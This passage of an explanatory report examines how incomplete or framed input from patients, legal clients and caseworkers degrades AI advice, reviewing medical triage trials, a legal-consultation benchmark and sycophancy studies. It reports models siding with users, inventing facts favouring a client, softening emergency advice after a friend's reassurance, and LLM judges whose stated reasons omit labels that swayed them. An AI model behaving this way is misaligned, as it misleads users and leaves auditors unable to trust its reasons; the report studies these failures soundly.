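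Participants imagined that they were the patient, chose one of the five options and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Bean and colleagues counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3 and one used Command R+. A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers, with no more than two per person.

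The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions directly.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most | 34.5% at most |
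| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose it after the conversation | 44.2% at most | 44.2% at most | 44.2% at most |

On average, the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, worse than the 47% that The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* reports for the control group.

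The control group may have done better because a web page about headaches lists the danger signs, so readers can compare these with their own symptoms and don't have to guess which facts to report. The trial did not test this explanation.

The gap of 60 percentage points applies only to naming conditions, and the gap for choosing what to do was smaller. The models alone chose correctly in only 56.3% of cases on average, so there was less accuracy to lose, and people using them did about as well as the control group. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. For a real patient, choosing what to do probably matters more than naming the condition, because it determines what care they get.

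### Where the conversations went wrong

A conversation like this can fail because the user leaves out a needed fact, because the model misreads what it receives, or because the user doesn't use good advice. Bean and colleagues found examples of all three when they read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario.

In 16 of the 30 conversations, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. The Decoder describes a conversation in which Command R+ missed gallstones after the participant left out where the pain was. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully say. One seems to have held facts back on purpose, to check the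 model's suggestions against them later. This is a reasonable way to test an adviser, but it can leave out facts the adviser needs.

The models also mishandled information they did receive. In two conversations, the model responded only to one term in the participant's message ("pre-eclampsia" and "Saudi Arabia", respectively) that was not central to the scenario. In two more, the model gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones after the participant provided further details. Two people described bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, and the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

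Even when the model mentioned the right condition, participants often didn't name it afterwards. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then named an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so picking from the model's suggestions at random would have been almost as accurate.

Across the three models, a relevant condition came up in an average of 94.9% of cases when the model had the full scenario and about 69% when a participant described it, a drop of 26 points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, so the drop that occurred while participants were describing the case makes up at most about 43% of the whole gap.

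Missing facts do not account for all of those 26 points, which also include the model's misreadings and conversations in which the participant may never have asked what the condition was. But missing facts may also have contributed to the later drop, because a model that has only a vague description may list the right condition among several wrong ones, which makes it harder for the user to pick out. The trial could have separated these causes by including another group whose chatbot already had the full scenario.

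The transcripts provide a weak check because there are so few of them. The nine participants who never added to an incomplete first message make up 30% of the sample, which is close to 26 points, but the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

Real patients might do better than these participants because they feel their symptoms and have a stronger reason to be careful. They might do worse because, unlike the participants, they have no page written by doctors that contains all the decisive facts.

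### Do newer models ask for what is missing?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead doctor, says that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports this only for the models it tested. No one seems to have directly repeated the trial with models from 2026, although some smaller or different studies are relevant.

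In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026, using four scripted patients whose first messages were short and misspelled. One patient writes that they are throwing up and may have food poisoning. They also have diabetes and have skipped an insulin injection, so they may be developing ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

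All three models responded to the first message with advice on home care and a list of warning signs. None asked about chronic illness or regular medication. In a second version of the test, another language model played the patient and answered only the questions it was asked. Diabetes came up in one of three conversations before the scripted disclosure of the skipped insulin. When the researchers instructed the models to ask the most important questions before giving advice, diabetes came up in none.

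Once the patient disclosed the skipped insulin, every model identified the danger and recommended more urgent care. The models had the relevant medical knowledge, but their earlier replies didn't include a question about skipped insulin.

The three models were better at asking questions when the first message sounded alarming. When a patient wrote only "chest hurt", all three began with emergency warning signs and asked questions. A user's guess about what is wrong can therefore affect which missing facts the model asks about, and a patient who wrongly suspects food poisoning may get fewer useful questions than one who offers no explanation. Hua and colleagues ran each script only once per model and condition, so their results don't show how common these failures are.

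The user also has to see a question in time. In another example, GPT-5.5 answered the message about food poisoning with a long reply that ended in four questions, one about major medical conditions. A patient reassured by the earlier advice about crackers and toast might have stopped reading before reaching that question.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit health app users, who were describing their own symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot built on the same Google model. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four drew out more information before listing possible diagnoses. Among users who also reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, the four questioning versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one. An answer counted as accurate if the right diagnosis was among the chatbot's top five.

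This is better evidence than the Oxford transcripts that missing facts make a model's answers worse, because the people asked for more information were chosen at random. But the versions' instructions differed in other ways too, so the study does not isolate the effect of missing facts. It also used an old model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and measured the accuracy of the chatbot's list, not what users concluded from it.

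Users may be unable to tell when a conversation has missed something. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), 802 American adults used chatbots to prepare for medical appointments. Their ratings of the conversations did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings. A satisfied user may therefore have left out something a clinician would have wanted to know.

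### The client's belief and the court's record

People with a legal problem often have a theory about their case, and they tend to tell the facts that fit it. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models acting as lawyers can overcome this tendency.

Legal experts took 461 cases from published court opinions, 264 under Chinese law and 197 under American law. They wrote each important fact twice, once in everyday language as the client believed it and once as the court recorded it. For about 69% of the 5,532 facts, the court's version corrected, narrowed or rejected the client's.

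In one Chinese case, a factory worker signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan on the day they left hospital after an accident. An official assessment later found a permanent disability, for which the law provided much more. The worker believed the agreement was invalid because the factory had applied pressure. An appeal court cancelled the agreement, but on the ground that it was grossly unfair. The worker had signed before anyone assessed the disability, without knowing that the factory had applied the day before for official recognition of the injury. A client who thinks the case is about pressure has little reason to mention the date of that application.

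In the test, a language model plays the client and has only the client's version of the facts. The model under test plays the lawyer. It can question the client for up to ten turns and must then write a memo analysing the case. A panel of LLM judges compares the conversation and the memo with both versions of the facts. Human legal experts agreed with the panel on 95.5% of a sample of 422 scoring decisions.

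GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models at legal reasoning. Its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fact coverage | Facts that the model collected, whether or not it interpreted them correctly | 0.837 |
| Inquiry | Follow-up questions and checks that the experts considered necessary | 0.576 |
| Fact resolution | Facts that the memo kept, corrected or qualified in line with the court's record | 0.583 |
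| Issue resolution | Legal points that the experts said the memo should address | 0.541 |
| Fidelity | Claims in the memo that the conversation supported | 0.934 |

The score for legal reasoning, 0.562, is the average of fact resolution and issue resolution. It is much lower than fact coverage because a model can collect a fact and still repeat the client's mistake about it. If the worker says the factory's pressure made the agreement invalid, a memo that repeats this as true has covered the point without resolving it. On these averages, GPT-5.5 correctly handled about 70% of the facts it collected (0.583 / 0.837).

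Some of that loss still comes from the input. GPT-5.5 asked roughly 58% of the questions that the experts considered necessary, and a model that never asks when the factory applied for recognition can't use the date in its argument. Across the 26 models, scores for gathering information and for legal reasoning were closely correlated (r = 0.94). This fits the idea that missing facts lead to bad reasoning, but more capable models may be better at both.

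The court's record is also a demanding standard for a first consultation. Courts reach their findings after both sides have presented evidence, whereas the model had ten turns with one client and could not see any documents. Zhang and colleagues tried to keep the test fair by checking that a lawyer could discover or reasonably infer each of the client's mistakes from the undisputed facts. A real lawyer would still have asked to see the settlement, so the scores probably understate what the same models could do if they could read the documents.

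### Deferential and withdrawn clients

Zhang and colleagues ran every case with four kinds of client. The cooperative client volunteers information and answers directly. The dependent client is friendly but unsure what matters, and so defers to the lawyer. The withdrawn client gives short, evasive answers, and the adversarial client challenges the lawyer's questions. The client's beliefs about the case are the same in all four versions.

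The models collected less information and produced worse legal reasoning with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones. Performance fell much less with adversarial clients. This may be because someone who argues with a lawyer reveals much more than someone who politely agrees with everything.

In the factory case, a withdrawn client might say that they signed on the day they left hospital and later heard that the injury was "grade ten". They might not mention the application date, the waiver in the agreement or the earlier payments unless the lawyer asked about specific documents.

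The people who most need guidance are therefore the most likely to lose out. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that shame, fear and worry about not being believed can make people disclose less, especially if they have suffered abuse. If a legal advice service used such a model, its errors would affect some clients more than others. A deployer that tested the system only with cooperative clients would overestimate how well it worked and might never notice this disparity.

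### When the model adopts the client's story

A model that receives an incomplete or one-sided account can also make that account look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a form of *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. In a legal consultation, the model takes the client's understanding of the dispute as its starting point and finds legal arguments to support it, though it may never explicitly agree with the client.

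In one of their examples, an employee claims that the employer underpaid a bonus by treating them as an accountant when they were a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6 asked many relevant questions and covered 95% of the facts. Its memo scored a perfect 1.0 for fidelity, but only 0.1 for fact resolution and 0 for issue resolution. The memo concentrated on unpaid wages and the change of position without first establishing whether any contract or policy entitled the employee to the bonus, which is the point on which the claim would probably fail.

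In the other example, a withdrawn client complains about an online post that reported suspected abuse of a child. The client avoids saying whether the post masked the child's face, whether it gave identifying details, or what the authorities had found. Kimi-K2.6 filled these gaps in the client's favour. Its memo treated the abuse report as fabricated and stated that the post showed the child's face and real name. The model scored 0 for both fact resolution and issue resolution.

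The mistake in the bonus case would be harder for a reviewer to catch. It was already in the client's account, so someone who compared that memo with the conversation would find support for every claim. The memo about the online post contained statements the client had never made, which the same comparison could have exposed.

The employee first needs to know whether the claim is likely to succeed, even if a lawyer is supposed to take the client's side. A memo that assumes it is could lead them into an expensive case that they will lose. Zhang and colleagues chose these two examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how often it happens.

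### What prepared cases hide

Most tests of medical and legal AI start from a description written by an expert. An exam question about a vomiting patient will usually mention diabetes if the patient has it, because the expert has already done the mediator's job of choosing the facts that matter. A model can do well on such questions by assuming that the patient has no illness the text doesn't mention, but that assumption is dangerous when a patient doesn't think to mention an illness.

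Suppose a model gives the right advice in 95% of cases when the description is complete and in 40% when it is not, and that half of all users give a complete description. It then gives the right advice in 67.5% of cases overall (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40). Improving the model to 99% on complete descriptions would raise the total by only 2 points. Keeping the original model but increasing the share of users who give a complete description to 70% would raise it by 11 points. A test that uses only complete descriptions would show the smaller gain but not the larger one.

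Bean and colleagues tested their three models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions as their scenarios. The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the answers from participants using that model were correct.

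For doctors, finding out the facts is a large part of diagnosis. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and talking to the patient matched the final one. A test that begins with a finished description skips much of that work. Such tests are still useful for checking whether a model has the necessary knowledge. Without them, nobody could have told that the poor results in the Oxford trial came more from the conversations than from gaps in the models' knowledge.

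Simulated users can add the conversation to a test without the need to recruit people, but their results may not match those of real users. Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants, telling it that it was a patient without medical knowledge and should use everyday language. The simulated participants named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real ones. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated participants chose the right course of action or none did. The scenarios in which they were good at naming conditions also differed from those in which real people were.

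A language model told that it has no medical knowledge can probably still distinguish the symptoms that matter, so a simulated patient may volunteer a fact that a real one would leave out. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by giving their simulated legal clients only the client's mistaken version of events. Human readers recognised the intended style of client in 96.9% of the excerpts they checked, which shows that the simulation was consistent but not that it was realistic. A real client may be open about dates but evasive about money, or may start to trust the lawyer halfway through.

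The legal test also ends when the model submits its memo, so it can't measure whether a client would understand or follow the advice. In the Oxford trial, more than half of the gap in naming conditions arose after the model had replied.

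## Framing: the same facts presented differently

A caseworker who has found every relevant fact about Rosa Lind, and has room for all of them, still has to choose the words. Here are two versions of the same note:

- "Lind's weekly hours fell from 36 to 20 in March. Her landlord has given notice of two months' rent arrears. On 4 May she received €900, which her sister's letter calls a loan, repayable by September."
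- "On 4 May Lind received €900, which her sister's letter calls a loan, repayable by September. She still works 20 hours a week (36 until March). Her landlord has given notice of two months' rent arrears."

The first sounds like someone in trouble, and the second like someone with a job who has just come into money. *Framing* is wording, order, emphasis or attribution that changes how a reader judges the same facts.

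Two notes differ only in framing if someone who had either one could write the other without opening the file. Omission and compression fail this test because the reader can't recover a letter that was left out of the note, or tell that "some recent financial help from family" was a €900 loan.

An AI system that goes wrong because of framing therefore received the facts it needed, and a better system could avoid the mistake. Framing is also easier to test for than compression loss. If the system pays Lind when given one version and refuses her when given the other, a tester can tell that one of the decisions is wrong without knowing which.

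Wording can carry information, though. A caseworker may write that Lind "claims" the money is a loan because she hesitated over the question. The system should take the word into account only if this caseworker reserves it for cases where something seems off. The prompt rarely includes enough to tell whether the caseworker does this or writes "claims" about everybody.

### "My friend says it is nothing"

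Suppose a patient tells a chatbot about a swollen calf after a long flight and adds that a friend says it is nothing. The remark fails the rewriting test because nobody could infer the friend's opinion from the symptoms, so it is strictly an extra fact, and weak evidence about the leg. It also acts as a frame if it makes the swelling seem less worrying than the friend's knowledge justifies.

The weight the friend's remark deserves depends on how much less likely the friend would be to make it if the problem were serious. Suppose the symptoms alone give a 0.30 probability that the patient needs emergency care.

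| The friend | Chance of "it is nothing" if serious | Chance if not serious | Probability after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures everybody | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Has seen the leg but has no training | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Is a nurse who has examined the leg | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

If the chatbot recommends emergency care at a probability of 0.25 or above, the untrained friend's remark is enough to change its advice. A change of advice in a borderline case is therefore not proof of bad reasoning. In a clear emergency, where the symptoms alone gave a probability of 0.95, the same remark would lower it only to 0.93, so a change of advice would be much harder to defend.

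Even these figures assume that the patient had no choice about whom to quote. If the patient asked five such friends, at least one would be reassuring about 99% of the time even if the problem were serious, so quoting that friend would provide almost no evidence that the leg is fine. A friend who has only read the patient's description may also know nothing that the chatbot doesn't. The chatbot could settle much of this by asking who the friend is and whether they have seen the leg.

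### The ChatGPT Health test

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing whether remarks like the friend's changed its advice (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026).

The study used 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. It tested the chatbot on each of the 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, which covered every combination of two races, two genders, whether family or friends played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care. For each of the 960 prompts, the chatbot had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department.

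Three doctors had set the right answers in advance. For half of the vignettes, the borderline ones, they accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency. The researchers counted a "shift" whenever the chatbot's advice on a borderline vignette differed from its advice on the baseline version, which had no remark and no obstacle.

The advice shifted in 8 of 240 responses (3.3%) without the remark and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with it. Ramaswamy and colleagues report an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6).

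The *risk ratio*, which compares the two percentages directly, is 13.3 / 3.3, or 4.0. The figure of 11.7 does not mean "11.7 times as likely", because 11.7 times 3.3% is 39%, about three times the observed 13.3%. An *odds ratio* compares odds, meaning the number of responses that shifted divided by the number that didn't. Here the odds are 32/208 and 8/232, which gives a ratio of about 4.5.

The rest of the difference arises because the published figure comes from a statistical model that compares responses to the same case. Suppose that all the shifts occurred in 6 of the 30 borderline vignettes. Those six would account for 48 responses with the remark and 48 without. The advice would shift in 32 of the responses with the remark and 8 of those without, so the odds would be 2.0 and 0.2, and the odds ratio would be 10. The risk ratio would still be 4.0. This example is invented, but it shows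 how a few very sensitive cases can produce a large odds ratio when most patients would get the same advice either way.

The direction of the shifts is less clear than their size. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, which the paper's abstract describes as a majority. Eight of the 40 occurred without any remark, so at least 11 of the 32 that occurred with a remark must have been towards more urgent care, which is an odd response to reassurance. One of the paper's reviewers described the remarks as "false reassurance/alarm", and if some of them did express alarm, that would explain part of the upward movement. If none did, the remarks seem to have made the advice less stable as well as less urgent.

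Most of the shifts also stayed within the range that the doctors had accepted. Only 3 of the 480 responses to borderline vignettes recommended less urgent care than the doctors considered safe. For urgent and emergency vignettes with a single right answer, 17.9% of responses without the remark and 13.4% with it recommended care that was not urgent enough, a difference that was not statistically significant. On this evidence, a friend's reassurance could change ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases but rarely made it unsafe.

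### Criticism of the test

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said that it built the chatbot for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time.

The study's format was unusual because the prompt told the chatbot to pick one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question first. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much this affected that study's most widely reported result, that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. That figure comes from four vignettes about two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis.

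They gave those four vignettes to six other models. With the original prompt, 17% of the answers were not urgent enough. When they rewrote the vignettes as messages from a patient, the figure was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they had to answer with a single letter. LLM judges converted the free answers into single letters. Every free answer that counted as a failure still recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and many advised going the same day, or straight to the emergency department if a home test came out badly.

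This criticism weakens the 51.6% figure more than the result about family and friends. The prompts with and without the remark used the same format, so the format alone can't have produced the difference between them. The format may have changed the size of that difference, because having to choose a letter can turn a slight change of judgment into a whole step. It also prevented the chatbot from asking about the friend, whereas 37% of the free answers to the full set of 60 rewritten vignettes asked the patient a question.

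The rewriting was a test of framing because it was meant to change the wording but not the facts. A doctor checked the 60 rewrites and found that eight had changed the urgency or the content, for example by softening a warning sign, so the researchers replaced those eight. When the models had to answer with a letter, they were right 84.4% of the time on the patient's wording and 81.8% on the original prompt. The prompts also differed in other ways, such as whether they asked for an explanation, but an ordinary change of style evidently did not matter much on average.

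A reassuring remark had a far larger effect on one of the models. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the symptoms-only versions of the two emergencies under all 16 original conditions. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it for the patient with ketoacidosis in 8 of 8 prompts without the remark and 1 of 8 with it. For the patient with asthma, the figures were 5 of 8 and 2 of 8.

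These are only two vignettes, with one response to each prompt. But the results are more worrying than the odds ratio of 11.7, because the original study's doctors had judged both cases clear emergencies, where a layperson's opinion should hardly count. A deployer can't assume that a model will resist a remark like this just because another model did.

### Whose side is the user's?

A user who describes a dispute usually gives only their own account, as the clients in the legal tests did. If the model sides with the user, the reason may be a bias toward them or a lack of facts from the other party.

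Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, separated these causes. They used 60 disputes over matters such as an overhanging tree, an inheritance or a roommate's dishes. Each dispute had two accounts, one from each party, based on the same facts. They always gave the model both accounts in full, labelled one "my side" and the other "their side", and asked which side it would take. Each dispute appeared in four versions, covering both ways of assigning the labels and both orders of the accounts.

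In this design, the model has no missing facts to guess at. Differences in writing quality can't explain the result either, because the study compares the model's support for an account when it is labelled as the user's with its support for the same account when it is labelled as the opponent's. Averaging over the two orders removes any preference for whichever account came first. The only remaining difference is the label, which gives no information about who is right.

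Christian and Mazor measured support in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds that the model would pick a given side. Presenting an account as the user's rather than the opponent's raised support for it by an average of 9.34 logits in GPT-4.1 and 16.10 in Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. If GPT-4.1 would otherwise consider a dispute evenly balanced, a difference of 9.34 logits would give a party less than a 1% chance of winning as the opponent and more than a 99% chance as the user.

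Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes. GPT-4.1 also favoured the user on average, but it leaned against the user in a minority of disputes, so its errors partly cancel out in the average.

Measuring an effect in logits can make it look larger than it is in practice. A rise from 99% to 99.99% is 4.6 logits but would almost never change the verdict. The question "would you side with me or with them?" may also have prompted loyalty to the user in a way that "who is right?" would not. Both models are now old, but the study's design is much stronger than its choice of models and could be repeated on any system that receives submissions from two parties.

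Instructing the models not to be sycophantic did not solve the problem. Qwen remained heavily biased towards the user, while GPT-4.1 became biased against the user by an average of 5.94 logits. A deployer may therefore have to hide which party is the user instead of telling the model to ignore that information.

### The narrator and the narrator's mood

A mediator can also change the frame by changing who tells the story. Lind might write "I had to borrow €900", while her caseworker would write "the applicant borrowed €900".

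In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of framing with 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They first asked seven models to comment on the actions of "the narrator", then sent the models the same posts as if the user had written them.

One post came from a juror who recognised the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed the other jurors towards a conviction. A model called this highly unethical when it had to evaluate the narrator, but when the juror was the user, it wrote that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

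When the narrator became the user, the share of critical judgments that disappeared ranged from 27.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 46.3% for Llama 3.3. Changes in the other direction were rare.

Besides changing the narrator, the researchers asked for an evaluation in the first condition and made no request in the second, so some models may have left out a criticism because nobody had asked for one. People who post in this forum usually want a verdict, which makes that explanation weaker but doesn't rule it out. Christian and Mazor avoided the problem by asking the same question every time.

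The second part of the experiment by Li and colleagues is more convincing on this point. They still presented the post as the user's own and added only information about the user's recent mood, either in the system's instructions or in an earlier exchange. This made criticism rarer still for most models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's sycophancy, for example, rose by 17 to 25 percentage points. Loneliness and distress had the largest effects. When told that the juror had been feeling sad, the model wrote that it was understandable to feel some satisfaction.

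A juror's sadness is not evidence of whether the juror behaved properly. It may justify phrasing a criticism gently, but the researchers counted changes in a response's judgment, not its tone. The models often avoided taking a position rather than openly approving of what the user had done. Someone checking the transcripts for flattery could miss this, because a response that never mentions the problem contains nothing obviously false.

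Users may also convey their mood to the model unintentionally. Some chatbots store facts about their users, so a remark about a bad week could affect the answer to an unrelated question a month later. The user would still be the mediator of that input, despite having forgotten it.

Framing probably has the most influence when the facts support several readings. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Did They Mean?*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash 24 short descriptions of ambiguous situations, such as a supervisor who has become cold for no stated reason. Half were written in the first person and half in the third. Only 9 of the 72 responses preserved the ambiguity. The rest chose an interpretation or gave advice that assumed one.

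The models adopted the narrator's interpretation in 13 of 36 responses to first-person descriptions (36%) and 7 of 36 responses to third-person ones (19%). They replaced it with a different but equally confident interpretation in 3 first-person responses and 6 third-person ones. So a worried employee who writes "I" may be somewhat more likely to have the worry confirmed, while a friend who describes the employee's situation may be given another explanation.

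This is the weakest of the three studies. A difference of six responses could easily be due to chance, one researcher did all the coding, and the paired situations were comparable but not identical. The researchers collected the responses in March 2025 from models that are now old. The definition of preserving ambiguity was strict, since a response failed if it recommended any action that presupposed one reading. These limitations don't easily account for the low total of 9, which suggests that a model will often settle a question that a human adviser might leave open, and that the narrator's wording affects the answer it settles on.

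### Reasons that never mention the label

If a caseworker's wording influenced an AI system's decision, one might expect the system's stated reasons to reflect it. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLM judges mention this kind of influence.

Each judge read two answers to the same question or two pieces of creative writing, chose the better one and gave a short reason. The researchers attached an invented label to each text, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, and then swapped the labels. In the table, "shift" is how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first text when it was labelled 2025 than when it was labelled 1950. "Mentioned" is the share of reasons that referred to the date.

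| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Mentioned | Creative writing: shift | Mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

A sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on creative writing and never mentioned the date. The judges also tended to prefer texts labelled as written by a human to those labelled as written by a language model, and on factual questions they preferred texts attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary human. These effects were often smaller (6 points for GPT-4o on factual answers when the labels were "human" and "language model"), but the judges hardly ever mentioned the source in their reasons.

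Using the date is sometimes reasonable. A scientific explanation written in 1950 may well be out of date, so the label is weak evidence, like the friend's remark. There is much less reason to think a short story is better because it was written in 2025. But even where the label deserves some weight, the person affected can't challenge its use if the stated reason doesn't mention it.

The judges had to keep their reasons short, which may explain some of the omissions. They are also old models, and such labels may appear more often in the output of newer models that reason at length before answering. Marioriyad and colleagues tested 100 pairs of each kind, enough to show that these judges often omit the labels but not to predict how often this would happen in a benefit office.

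If a system's stated reasons don't mention a label, an auditor still can't treat that as evidence that the label had no effect. If Lind's caseworker had written that her sister "is an accountant" and the system had then accepted the loan as genuine, its reasons might refer only to the letter and the repayment date, and those reasons would be true and relevant. A mention of the label wouldn't show how much it affected the decision either. On factual questions, Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date label, yet their judgments shifted as much as those of most judges that never mentioned it.

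The researchers could detect the influence because they had the same texts with the labels swapped. An auditor with only one file and one set of reasons cannot make that comparison. In the ChatGPT Health test, the chatbot pointed out in one explanation that the asthma patient could still speak in full sentences. That prompt contained the reassuring remark, but the chatbot gave the same reason for several versions of the prompt without it.

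## Ways to limit the mediator's influence

Rewording a caseworker's note can show that framing changed a decision, but it can't reveal a letter that the caseworker left out of both versions. A city that wants to limit its caseworkers' influence therefore has to choose remedies for the faults it expects. Every remedy takes time or money, and some put a new mediator between the facts and the AI system.

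### Questions from the AI system

If Rosa Lind's page mentions only "some recent financial help from family", the AI system could ask how much she received and whether she has to repay it. Such questions can fill accidental gaps and make vague summaries more precise.

They may also deter deliberate omissions. A caseworker who left out the sister's letter would have to disclose the loan or lie about it, and most participants in the die-roll experiments avoided lying outright.

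Models rarely ask for missing details on their own. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on vaguer versions of 250 detailed requests that people had sent to a commercial assistant. In the vaguest version, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 responded with a question to 10.8% of the vaguest requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 8.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.6%.

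The researchers then tried to make a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, ask more often. The table shows how often it asked.

| Version of the model | Vaguest requests | Complete requests |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| With a prompt that encourages questions | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| With special training | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask questions almost as often when nothing was missing as when something was. For the training, a stronger model proposed several questions at each point in a conversation. The researchers scored each question by how many missing facts it brought in and how complete the final answer could then be, and trained Qwen to prefer high-scoring questions.

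Another language model played the user in these tests and answered every relevant question. Zhang, Bao and colleagues therefore consider their results an upper bound for real conversations. They also warn that a model trained to ask questions could collect personal information it doesn't need.

Asking more questions does not always help. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites a medical benchmark called MediQ, in which telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. *MedClarify* (2026) reports better results from a system that uses information theory to choose its questions. The researchers removed one type of information at a time from published medical cases, such as the laboratory results or the patient's history. Whichever type was missing, the system found the right diagnosis more often than the same model did without questions.

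A benefit office may need only a standard list of questions. In the Fitbit trial, Breda and colleagues found that chatbots that asked standard medical questions were about as accurate as chatbots that chose their own. The hardship fund could likewise ask every applicant, "Do you have to pay back any of the money you received this month?", so that it wouldn't rely on the model to detect that something was missing.

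Users may welcome the questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 people compared an ordinary health chatbot with one that asked about their circumstances. They significantly preferred the one that asked, even when judging efficiency. The comparison measured their preferences, not the accuracy of the answers.

Whether a question is worth its cost depends on how often the answer would change the decision. Suppose 30 of every 100 unexplained deposits are loans, and the fund would pay those 30 applicants if it knew. Refusing all 100 without asking would wrongly withhold €18,000. If each question takes €15 of staff time, asking about all 100 deposits costs €1,500. Asking also makes applicants wait, which could be serious for someone whose bill is due within the month.

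### Declining to decide

If nobody answers the question, the system can decline to decide, which researchers call *abstention*. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that several leading models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked a necessary fact (*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*).

The models sometimes detected the gap and answered anyway. After some training in abstention, a version of Qwen3 detected missing information in 77.8% of such questions but abstained in only 63.6%. Gu and colleagues then trained models to decide first whether a question was answerable, and to stop if it wasn't. With this method, models almost always abstained when they detected a gap, but it doesn't help with gaps they miss.

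More capable models are not necessarily better at abstaining from answering. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found no improvement with model size across 20 datasets. Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining, although a carefully written system prompt helped. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), seven reasoning models were worse than people at abstaining, even though such models tended to identify the missing information early.

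Abstention protects the applicant only if somebody then looks for the missing fact. If the hardship fund does not pay an applicant until the system decides, abstaining has the same effect as a refusal in the meantime. A caseworker could then deliberately withhold money from an applicant by leaving out a document the system needs.

### Access to the source record

The city could give the system every document it holds about Lind, so that no caseworker has to select or summarise anything. This would remove most of the omissions, vague phrases and loaded words introduced by the caseworker's page, but it would not add facts that the documents don't contain. For example, South Africa's automated bank checks had direct access to deposits, but not to the reasons for them.

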